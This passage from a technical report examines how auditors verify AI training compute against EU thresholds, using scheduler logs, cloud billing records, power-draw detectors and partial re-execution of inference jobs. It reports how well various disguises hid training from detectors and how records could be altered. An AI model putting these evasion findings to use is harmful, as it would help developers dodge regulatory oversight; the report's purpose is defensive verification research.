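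For rented chips, the auditor can compare the log with the provider's invoices. The auditor can also look for gaps in the job numbers, which Slurm normally assigns in sequence. A missing block suggests missing records, though the cause may be innocent, as with the unsaved jobs at SiFive.

### A worked example

Suppose the example developer also releases a smaller model and reports 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, less than half the EU threshold. The auditor finds six runs that might be relevant. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

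| Run | Label | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP | Link to the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Research | 8,192 | 40 | 40% | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | Wrote the checkpoint that B started from |
| B | Training | 4,096 | 30 | 40% | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Wrote the checkpoint that C started from |
| C | Training | 512 | 20 | 40% | 3.5 × 10²³ | Learner updates, wrote the released checkpoint |
| D | Inference | 2,048 | 20 | 10% | 3.5 × 10²³ | Generated the rollouts for C |
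| E | Evaluation | 256 | 10 | 10% | 2 × 10²² | Produced scores that only staff read |
| F | Research | 1,024 | 5 | 40% | 1.8 × 10²³ | None found |

The calculation for run A is

8,192 chips × 3,456,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This run is above the EU threshold on its own. The company reported only B and C. Under the EU guidelines, A and D also count, which brings the total to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines exclude E as purely diagnostic work, and F is not counted unless a link is found later.

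Run A accounts for 97% of the difference. Its compute counts as training compute because the released model descends from A's weights, even if A was an experiment when the engineer submitted it. The logs cannot show whether anyone noticed the outdated label before the company filed its report.

"None found" also doesn't prove that there is no link. The settings file that linked F to the model may be missing, so the auditor should ask what happened to the outputs of every large run with no known link.

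### Restarts, failures and shared jobs

In a real log, run A would be split across many records. The Meta clusters stop every job after seven days, so a 40-day run needs at least six jobs. Hardware failures would split it further. Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days on the larger Meta cluster. At that rate, a run on 1,024 eight-chip machines would fail about every 3.6 hours, or about 270 times in 40 days.

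Kokolis and colleagues use the term "job run" for all the scheduler jobs that make up one piece of work. When a health check stops a job, their system restarts it under the same job number, but other jobs in the run may have different numbers. An auditor can match the jobs by working folder, size and checkpoint path. Step numbers are better evidence, because each later job should resume near the step where an earlier one saved its weights. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory reconstructed the progress of two large runs this way in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, using each submission's start and end times and first and last steps.

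Filtering out jobs that did not finish would seriously undercount training compute. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs on the larger Meta cluster, but those jobs used 18.7% of its chip time. Most of them had probably saved useful weights before they failed. Jobs that fail at the start matter much less. On the Japanese cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe, 16.9% of jobs ended as failed, but they used only 0.3% of the chip time.

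After a failure, the run repeats the steps since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, which Kokolis and colleagues found typical for larger jobs, each failure loses half an hour of work on average. Run A would lose about 133 hours, or 14% of its time. At the smaller Meta cluster's failure rate, it would lose 5%. A company facing so many failures would probably save checkpoints more often and lose less.

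The EU guidelines do not mention steps lost in a crash, but their general rule suggests leaving them out, because the lost weights contributed nothing to the model. With a 14% loss, run A alone falls to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, although the model's total stays well above it. The auditor should state both figures and deduct the loss only from a total based on elapsed time, because a total based on the tokens in the finished run already leaves out the repeated steps.

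The auditor can split a shared job using the methods described earlier, by hours if the job's output records when the work changed, or by tokens if it records which requests the job served.

### The error from utilisation

Logs record chips and time fairly exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. If runs A, B and C had averaged 20% utilisation, the rebuilt total would be 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. At 60%, it would be 2.4 × 10²⁵. The total crosses the threshold at about 24%, and utilisation in real training can be lower than that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks.

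If a log contains a figure called "GPU utilisation", it usually gives the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, rather than the share of its peak speed that it reached. In Konishi and colleagues' logs, the median for jobs on 17 to 32 machines was 98.4%, while benchmark training runs on the same cluster reached 36 to 41% of peak speed. Using 98.4% for run A would overstate its compute by a factor of about two and a half.

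Utilisation figures from the training software can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-chip job that reported 54% utilisation, although the chips' counters indicated 26%. The software had used the wrong formula for the model's design and overstated the operations roughly threefold. Only about 20% of the workloads on those clusters reported a utilisation figure.

Pedersen and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that needs no information about the model:

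utilisation ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix units are active × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

If a chip's matrix units are active in half of all cycles and its clock runs at 80% of the maximum, the estimated utilisation is 40%. In a comparison with the software's figures for 608 training jobs, the average gap for groups of jobs with at least 768 chips was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or 2 to 12% of the reported utilisation. That is well within the 30% margin that the EU guidelines allow.

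The counters include recomputation, which companies may leave out of the EU total, so the estimate can be somewhat high. The auditor also has to know the number format, because the same reading on an H100 means twice as much compute in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

The speed figure also has to cover the same period as the hours it is applied to. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's pre-training ran at 21% of peak speed in steady operation but averaged 18% once the slow periods after restarts were included. Applying the 21% figure to the whole run would overstate its compute by about a sixth.

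The parameter method doesn't require a utilisation figure. If run A's settings file lists 150 billion parameters and its output shows 12.6 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 150 billion × 12.6 trillion ≈ 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the methods produced very different results, the auditor would have reason to inspect the settings and counters more closely.

### Job records that do not fit their label

Before tracing every job, an auditor can look for records that do not match their label, and size is the easiest thing to check. Most evaluations at the Shanghai laboratory needed only a few chips. A job labelled "evaluation" that ran on 4,000 chips would stand out, though the company could have packed many small tests into it.

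Job duration helps identify a training run only after the auditor joins the records of its restarts. Fewer than 5% of the Shanghai jobs lasted more than a day, partly because pre-training jobs often failed. Several weeks of nearly continuous jobs from the same folder are better evidence of a training run than the length of any one record.

The way a job fails can also help distinguish training from evaluation and inference. In most large training runs, one broken machine stops all the others, and the whole group restarts from a checkpoint. One 1,024-chip job at Meta restarted 35 times and displaced other jobs 548 times. Inference servers that answer separate requests can usually carry on when one of them fails. On one Shanghai cluster, only 6.7% of evaluation tasks had errors, none of which came from a chip or the links between chips.

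Regular checkpoint writes, which appear in storage records, are probably the best sign of training, because an inference job doesn't need to keep saving weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Konishi and colleagues planned for several terabytes of checkpoints every hour.

A job's placement and priority help separate large runs from routine work. Machines training a model exchange data constantly, so Slurm tries to place them close together on the network. An auditor can check for this by comparing the machine names in the log with a network map. Large jobs at Meta tended to have the highest priority. The Shanghai laboratory reserved most of its chips for pre-training, while evaluations waited longest despite being small and short. A job labelled "research" that had reserved machines and top priority was probably important to the company.

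A large experiment that the company later discarded could show all of these signs and still be correctly labeled. The signs can identify a large training run, but only its link to the released model shows whether it belongs in the total. A search for large jobs would also miss rollouts split across a thousand ordinary-sized jobs.

### Classifying jobs automatically

Researchers who run shared supercomputers have tried to identify programs without relying on their names. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) use fuzzy hashes, short fingerprints that stay similar when a program changes slightly. They collected 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications at the University of Basel and tested their classifier on 2,645 of them. Of these test files, 852 came from applications absent from its training data and should have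 been labelled "unknown". The classifier's average F1 score, which penalises both missed programs and false matches, was 90%.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) collected similar fingerprints from running jobs on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, along with details of each process and its software environment. It could recognise repeated runs of known programs and match unknown ones to similar software. The method may work less well on AI clusters, where most jobs start the same Python program and differ mainly in their scripts and settings. Training and evaluation jobs could then have the same fingerprint for the main program.

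An auditor can learn much less from scheduler records alone. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a search through 500,000 Slurm jobs for language-model serving software. Only 903 could be recognised, perhaps partly because few users were serving models. The records did not give the model, the number format or the number of tokens per second. The researchers did not read the job scripts because of privacy concerns, but an auditor with legal access could.

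Classifiers can also use hardware measurements. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) presents data from 3,430 jobs that researchers ran and labelled themselves, covering ten kinds of neural network. The classifiers' task was to tell the ten kinds apart, and according to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but telling networks apart is different from separating training from inference or a final run from an experiment.

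Heim and colleagues doubt that such results would hold in commercial data centres, where software and hardware vary more. They also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The two Shanghai clusters ran about 684,000 GPU jobs in six months, so a 5% error rate would have meant about 34,000 misclassified jobs.

### What cloud providers can already see

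If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider has a second set of records. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues learned about these records from privacy policies, public data and six interviews with providers.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details | Yes |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours used | Yes |
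| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Machine | Chip activity, memory traffic | Some do |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No |

Billing records are the most useful for checking completeness, because customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter them. They give an upper limit on the customer's compute. For example, Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. A customer that never had that much capacity, from any provider or in its own data centres, could not have done that many operations in 90 days at that utilisation.

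Network records can narrow the estimate by showing which machines exchanged data and so probably worked on the same job, but they do not show which model the job was building. Later work has not changed this assessment much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also concludes that providers' existing systems cover the core indicators needed for monitoring.

If a company spreads its work across several providers, each provider sees only part of it. An auditor would have to combine their records, or the providers would need a way to share them without revealing business secrets.

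### Records written by the audited company

The method's main weakness is that the company under audit writes most of the records. Staff choose the names of folders, datasets and jobs, and administrators may be able to edit or delete entries. Routine deletion may also have removed old records. If a company keeps job logs for six months and began pre-training ten months before release, the records of the model's largest run could be missing.

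Append-only records make later changes visible. Each new entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The company also has to give an outsider the latest hash regularly; otherwise it could rebuild the whole chain undetected. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs training jobs and signs a record with hashes of the dataset and the finished model, so a verifier can check that nobody has replaced either. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. More importantly, a signature shows that a record has not changed since someone made it, but not that the label was right or that every job has a record.

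Compute accounting is a way to deal with jobs missing from the scheduler logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce signed receipts for their work, which a company could combine to show that it did not train a model above a threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if the verifier knows the company's total compute from another source, the company can account for all of it only by disclosing every receipt. The check would fail if the company had an undeclared chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a simpler version, in which data centre operators keep a register of workloads, but the verifier has to trust their entries.

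A cloud provider's copy of the logs is harder for the developer to change, and it may survive after the developer deletes its own. No such copy exists for chips that the developer owns. Some providers have close financial ties to the AI companies they serve. Heim and colleagues warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports in such cases, and recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

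Hardware meters could provide a record that the company does not write. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting the rhythm of training in a building's power supply. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. An auditor could compare the times when the meter detected training with the scheduler log. If the meter showed training on machines that the log listed as idle or serving customers, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

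Meters have to be trustworthy too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that first learns the electrical pattern of permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without showing a fault. Meters inside the chips might give more detail, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering among the open problems.

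Even a perfect meter could only have confirmed that 8,192 chips trained something for 40 days, which is consistent with the company's "research" label for run A. To check that label, the auditor still needs the checkpoint path that connects run A to the released model, and that path comes from the company's own files.

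## Telling training from inference by chip signals and power draw

A verifier who does not want to rely on a company's logs can measure the chips while they work. Training and inference do the same arithmetic with different timing, so a chip's power draw rises and falls in different patterns. Between June and November 2026, researchers published four tests of detectors that use these patterns to check what chips are doing.

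### What a meter records during training and serving

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), calculate the weight changes (the backward pass), exchange their results and update the weights. In a large run, the chips go through these stages together and wait for the slowest chip. Power draw is high during the two passes and drops during the exchange.

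According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting data centres from power swings, the drop may be 80 to 95% of a large cluster's load, occurring in a fraction of a second and recurring every few seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows that the power draw of eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model forms a square wave, with regular drops on all the machines at once. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), the swings during fine-tuning became more pronounced as the number of machines grew. The largest runs, which matter most for a compute threshold, may therefore be the easiest to recognise.

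Serving has no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) found that a chip's power closely follows the number of requests it is handling. Reading a prompt uses 80 to 90% of the chip's rated power, and writing the answer uses 40 to 60%.

The level of chip activity alone does not distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 unusual inference settings on an H100. In 101 of them, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. A detector therefore also has to track how the readings change over time.

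The training pattern can also disappear for innocent reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site whose engineers worried that the power swings would endanger the grid. They ran software to smooth the swings, which removed the training pulses from the site's power use. A verifier has to know whether a site smooths its load before concluding anything from a steady reading.

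### June: the chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's management software, NVML, provides once a second. The readings include power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and contain no information about the model's weights or training data. Their tests covered nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres, with up to eight chips working together.

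The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (16 in the paper's table), such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window by 166 features, such as its average power and how regularly its power rose and fell. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each window as training or not.

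To test the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted it to four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others as training. Accuracy averaged 97.6% in a harder test that left out one ordinary workload at a time. On chip models it had not been fitted to, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate for ordinary work.

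These results come from single machines, whereas a large training run uses thousands. None of the inference runs served many users at once, which is what most of a company's inference chips do. The 3.1% false alarm rate could be higher or lower for that kind of work.

### September: a probe on one chip's power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe picks up the magnetic field around the cables, so it needs no software on the machine. It took 10 million samples a second in five-second recordings.

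The 930 recordings cover 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Training accounts for 510 recordings, inference for 170 and the other workloads for 250. Gargiulo and Kulp also used a random forest, but they grouped the recordings by model and always tested it on models it had not been trained on. It sorted 97% of recordings correctly into the three classes. Always guessing "training" would have been right for 55%.

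The weight update was especially useful for recognising training. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 samples a second, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

For the inference recordings, the chip processed prompts in large batches but never generated text. This makes the test harder in one way, because processing a prompt closely resembles the forward pass of training. But the test leaves out text generation, which a chatbot's chips do for much of the day. The sample is also too small to establish a very low false alarm rate. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on the 170 inference recordings, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

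### October: a meter for a whole facility

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it records the combined load of everything inside. The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data looks for one large training run's rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, a range chosen to cover typical training steps. It works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
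2. Measure how strong each frequency is in each frame, compared with the other frequencies.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping between distant ones.
4. Report training if the path's average strength exceeds a threshold.

The third step allows for changes in pace, because a real run slows down when a chip overheats or a network link is congested. With moderate drift, this method detected all of the training runs, while a simpler test for one fixed frequency detected only 23%. With the largest drift, this method detected 96%. Each figure comes from 200 simulated training traces, and the researchers set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on 200 traces without a large training run.

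The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility. They based the simulated training on published data, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces. The false alarm rate depends on how realistic the simulated inference is, so it is less certain than the detection rate.

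Kimpson and colleagues also tried three classifiers on simulated loads that they expected to cause trouble. Each classifier had a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary inference. The table gives the share of traces that each scored as training.

| Simulated load | Is it training? | Scored as training |
|---|---|---|
| A program that does every training step but discards the update | No | 100% |
| A program that calculates weight changes but never applies them | No | 97–100% |
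| A non-AI program with a regular cycle | No | 100% |
| A chip's power controller switching up and down | No | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive at regular intervals | No | 100% |
| Training mixed with an equal load of other work | Yes | 100% |
| Asynchronous training with an irregular pace | Yes | 47–100% |

Kimpson and colleagues note that running a large set of evaluations in bulk may produce a regular cycle, because the chips repeat the same forward passes together. A correct "evaluation" label could therefore look false. A verifier who found such a cycle would have reason to ask about the job, but not evidence that it was mislabelled.

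The low scores for asynchronous training matter because many training systems no longer keep all their chips synchronized. However, the test used a simple simulated run with a drifting pace, and one of the three classifiers detected it every time. The scores suggest that real asynchronous training could be missed, but they are a poor guide to how often.

### November: a check on declared work

A job's label declares what the chips are doing, and a verifier can test that declaration without knowing what training looks like. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. A monitor learned only from the declared activities of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It then flagged any five-second window that differed too much from those activities.

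The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, though it had no examples of training to learn from. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously over that day's recordings, with an alarm starting once it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training during declared serving, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all of them as detected, typically within 3 seconds, including 47 that began when an alarm was already active.

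It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. It raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but the data are also consistent with a rate as high as six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor indicates that the chip is running an undeclared program, which may not be training. The alarm was active 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have a legitimate explanation.

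The monitor also needs a complete set of reference recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for almost all declared idle time, so the verifier would notice the mistake. A different gap in the recordings left the monitor unable to detect training but caused no alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends running some known training to check for this. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Recordings from a single day were also not enough, because a check based on them flagged 29% of the same serving work on other days.

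Kimpson's recordings also provided a new test of the September method. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, one with their examples of disguised training and one without. The first flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. The second flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one run of hidden training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%. Still, high accuracy in one laboratory did not guarantee a low false alarm rate in another using the same chip model.

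### How often the detectors caught disguised training

A company that mislabels a training job by accident has no reason to disguise its power use, so the results for ordinary training apply. If it mislabels the job on purpose, it may also try to make the chips look as if they are doing something else, which all four studies tested for.

Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 kinds of disguise, leaving each kind out of the classifier's training data before testing on it. The classifier caught 92% of the disguised training on average, but only 43% for the hardest kind. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2%, but that is the classifier's accuracy over the whole collection. The classifier caught nearly all disguised training that ran on several chips at once. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and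 88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a test for the brief dip in current during a weight update.

In the October simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected at least 95% of disguised training in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a day of observation still exposed 87% of those runs. Kimpson's November monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every disguise tested. However, the tests did not include the kind of disguise that had caused the most trouble in June and September, and nobody had adapted the disguises to defeat the monitor.

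The September disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, and the two most effective October disguises required 93 to 267% more computation to train a small model equally well. At 93%, a run that normally takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.93 × 10²⁵, and the company would have to account for the extra chip time under some other label. Nobody knows whether the overhead would be as high for a large model.

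### Readings from inside and outside the chip

The studies took their readings in three different places.

| | Chip's own sensors | Probe on the chip's cables | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the readings | The operator's software | The verifier's probe | The verifier's meter |
| What it measures | Nine quantities | Current | Total power |
| Samples per second | 1 | About 200,000 to 10 million | At least 2 |
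| What the verifier has to install | Software on each machine | A probe on each chip | A meter on the supply |
| Largest test | 8 chips | 1 chip | Simulation only |

The sensors inside a chip are the cheapest option because they already exist and reading them does not slow the work. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could supply false readings, and that a better classifier would not solve this problem.

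Rahman and Tajdari's results assume tamper-proof sensor readings, digitally signed data, and a check that nobody has changed the monitoring software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and firmware do not exist yet.

The problem is smaller when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider controls the machines and can read the sensors itself, while the developer controls only the programs that run on them. The provider's readings are independent of the developer unless the two collude. A developer with its own data centres controls both the machines and the programs, so a verifier there would need outside measurements.

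Readings taken outside the chip are harder to falsify, but someone has to fit the instruments, protect them and probably inspect them regularly. These readings can also show activity that the chip's sensors miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a metered wall plug and compared the plug's power readings with the chip's for 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the wall reading rose by almost exactly as much as the chip's. During some disguised runs, the rest of the computer used an extra 100 watts or more, which only the wall plug recorded.

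Power measurements do not give a reliable estimate of FLOP, because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation in 16-bit arithmetic, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. At those rates, 10 gigawatt-hours could supply between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across all the number formats they tested, the highest energy per operation was about 25 times the lowest.

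They also calculated how much extra computation a company could hide without contradicting the power readings. In the worst case, it could hide up to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format over the same period. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip runs some formats faster than others. With several further restrictions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. A power meter can therefore help show what kind of work is running, but a verifier needs other evidence to determine how much work is running.

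### False alarms among many honest jobs

A false alarm rate that looks low in a laboratory can produce a great many alarms in a large company. Suppose a detector has a 1% false alarm rate and checks 100,000 honest jobs labelled "inference". It will raise about 1,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 training jobs with the same label and the detector catches 95% of them, it will raise 95 correct alarms. Only about 9% of all its alarms are then correct:

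95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 95 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The 3% row is close to Rahman and Tajdari's result, but their rate applies to 30-second windows, and a job that runs for hours contains hundreds of them. If a single flagged window raised an alarm, almost every long job would trigger one.

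A similar problem arises when every chip has its own monitor. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, monitors on the example developer's 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm, and chips working on the same job would often trigger alarms together. But even a small fraction of that number would be too many for any inspector to investigate.

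The verifier can reduce false alarms by combining evidence over a longer period. Kimpson and colleagues added up the facility meter's evidence from all the five-minute windows in a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this combined test raised three false alarms. The verifier could also raise the detector's threshold, but would then miss more real training.

A verifier who is checking a compute total can also ignore small jobs, but must first group related ones. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs are large enough to affect whether a model crosses a threshold, a 1% false-positive rate gives 10 false alarms, which a small team could investigate.

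Checking alarms against other evidence, such as scheduler logs, would help too. Suppose a separate check also has a 1% false alarm rate and catches 95% of mislabelled training. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, requiring both to agree would leave about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms and about 90 of the 95 correct ones. Adding a second detector that uses the same power readings would not help in this way, because a regular batch of evaluations could cause false alarms in both.

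### The same computation for different purposes

A verifier with an error-free detector would learn only what kind of computation the chips performed, and would still not know which jobs belong in a training total. The table compares what the detector would show with how the EU guidelines treat each kind of work.

| Work | What a perfect detector would report | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|---|
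| Answering customers | Inference | No, unless the answers become training data |
| Evaluation | Inference | No |
| Generating private training data | Inference | Yes |
| Generating rollouts | Inference | Yes |
| Learner updates | Training | Yes |
| Training a reward model | Training | No |
| An abandoned training experiment | Training | No, unless the company reuses its weights or data |

Rollouts are the most important case because they use so much compute. None of the four detection studies included reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested these detectors on real rollouts. But rollouts probably look like other text generation, since they usually run on the same serving software.

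*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It describes the system that generated the rollouts as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Rollouts took 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to the larger reasoning model. Treating high power draw as a sign of training would have picked out the wrong chips. Those generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

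How a company arranges its chips also affects what a detector can find. If the same chips take turns generating rollouts and updating weights, a detector should find signs of training, and an "inference" label on the whole job would raise an alarm. If rollouts run on their own chips, those chips never update weights, so a detector would find no signs of training on them.

Suppose the example developer generates rollouts on separate chips from the learner's and labels those 14 million chip-hours "inference". A perfect detector would also classify every rollout job as inference, and the company would still report the model as below 10²⁶ FLOP. The power readings would be the same whether the generated text went to customers or to the learner, so they cannot show that the learner used it to update the model.

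## Checking a label by re-running jobs and tracing their outputs

Power readings cannot show where generated text went, so a verifier has to examine the text itself to learn what an inference job was for. Re-running the job shows whether the declared model could have produced the text. Tracing the text through the company's storage shows whether a model was later trained on it. Rollouts booked as inference would pass the first check, but the second would show that they were used for training.

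### Re-running a sample of inference jobs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a check known as partial re-execution. The company declares which model each job ran and on which inputs. The verifier draws some jobs at random, runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. For each request, the company has to store:

- the prompt and the output;
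- the exact version of the weights;
- the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects each token;
- the number format, the software version and preferably the kind of chip.

The text takes up little space. If the example developer's chatbot writes 100 trillion tokens a year, they take up about 210 terabytes at 17 bits each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of storing usage data at roughly 0.01% of the cost of the inference, or less. The weights can need more space, because each version of a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 1 terabyte in 16-bit format. A chatbot may go through a few versions a year, but reinforcement learning with 1,000 updates produces 1,000 versions, which take about 1,000 terabytes.

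A re-run seldom reproduces the output exactly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, and the order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and always chose the most likely token, but produced 80 different outputs.

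The method removes most of this variation by re-running the job with the same seed. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same random numbers, so only rounding can change the choice, and over 98% of tokens match. Where a token differs, the verifier measures how far its score fell below that of the token chosen in the verifier's own run. The verifier then averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on every kind of chip it accepts.

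With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits. It was less sensitive when the verifier accepted several kinds of chip, and for one model a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. Checking is often three to five times as fast as generating, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that needs even less computation, because it recalculates only randomly chosen paths through the network, from an output back to the input.

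Some methods compare the model's internal values instead of its choice of tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a match from these methods confirms only that the text is consistent with the model, not that the model wrote it.

Re-running jobs would help expose learner updates booked as inference, because the company would have no real output to match the declared job. It could generate matching text afterwards, but that would use about as much compute as the declared inference, and it would have to account for those chip-hours too.

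### Keeping customer data private

The company can run the comparison in a secured cluster that releases only the result, so the verifier does not have to read customers' conversations. To stop the company from choosing convenient records, the verifier needs a fingerprint, or hash, of each record from the time of the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that calculate hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The company keeps the text, and when the verifier picks one of the hashes it holds, the company has to send the matching text to the secured cluster.

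*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests further protections, such as deleting data after a few days and letting large customers store their own logs. Deleting data that soon would prevent a verifier from checking a job months later, when the company files its report. The verifier would have to draw samples throughout the year, or choose hashes early and ask the company to keep only those records.

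Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a secured cluster, but they have been slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs of ordinary commercial inference that anyone could check on a normal processor without learning the weights or the model's design. Such a proof would show that a valid calculation exists, but not which chip performed it or what the company did with the answer.

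### How many jobs to check

If a share *p* of the jobs have a false label and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 5% of jobs are mislabelled and the verifier checks 59 at random, the chance of catching at least one mislabelled job is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%. This assumes that checking a mislabelled job always exposes it. If a check exposes a mislabelled job only 80% of the time, the verifier needs 74 checks for the same 95% chance.

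| Share of jobs mislabelled | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

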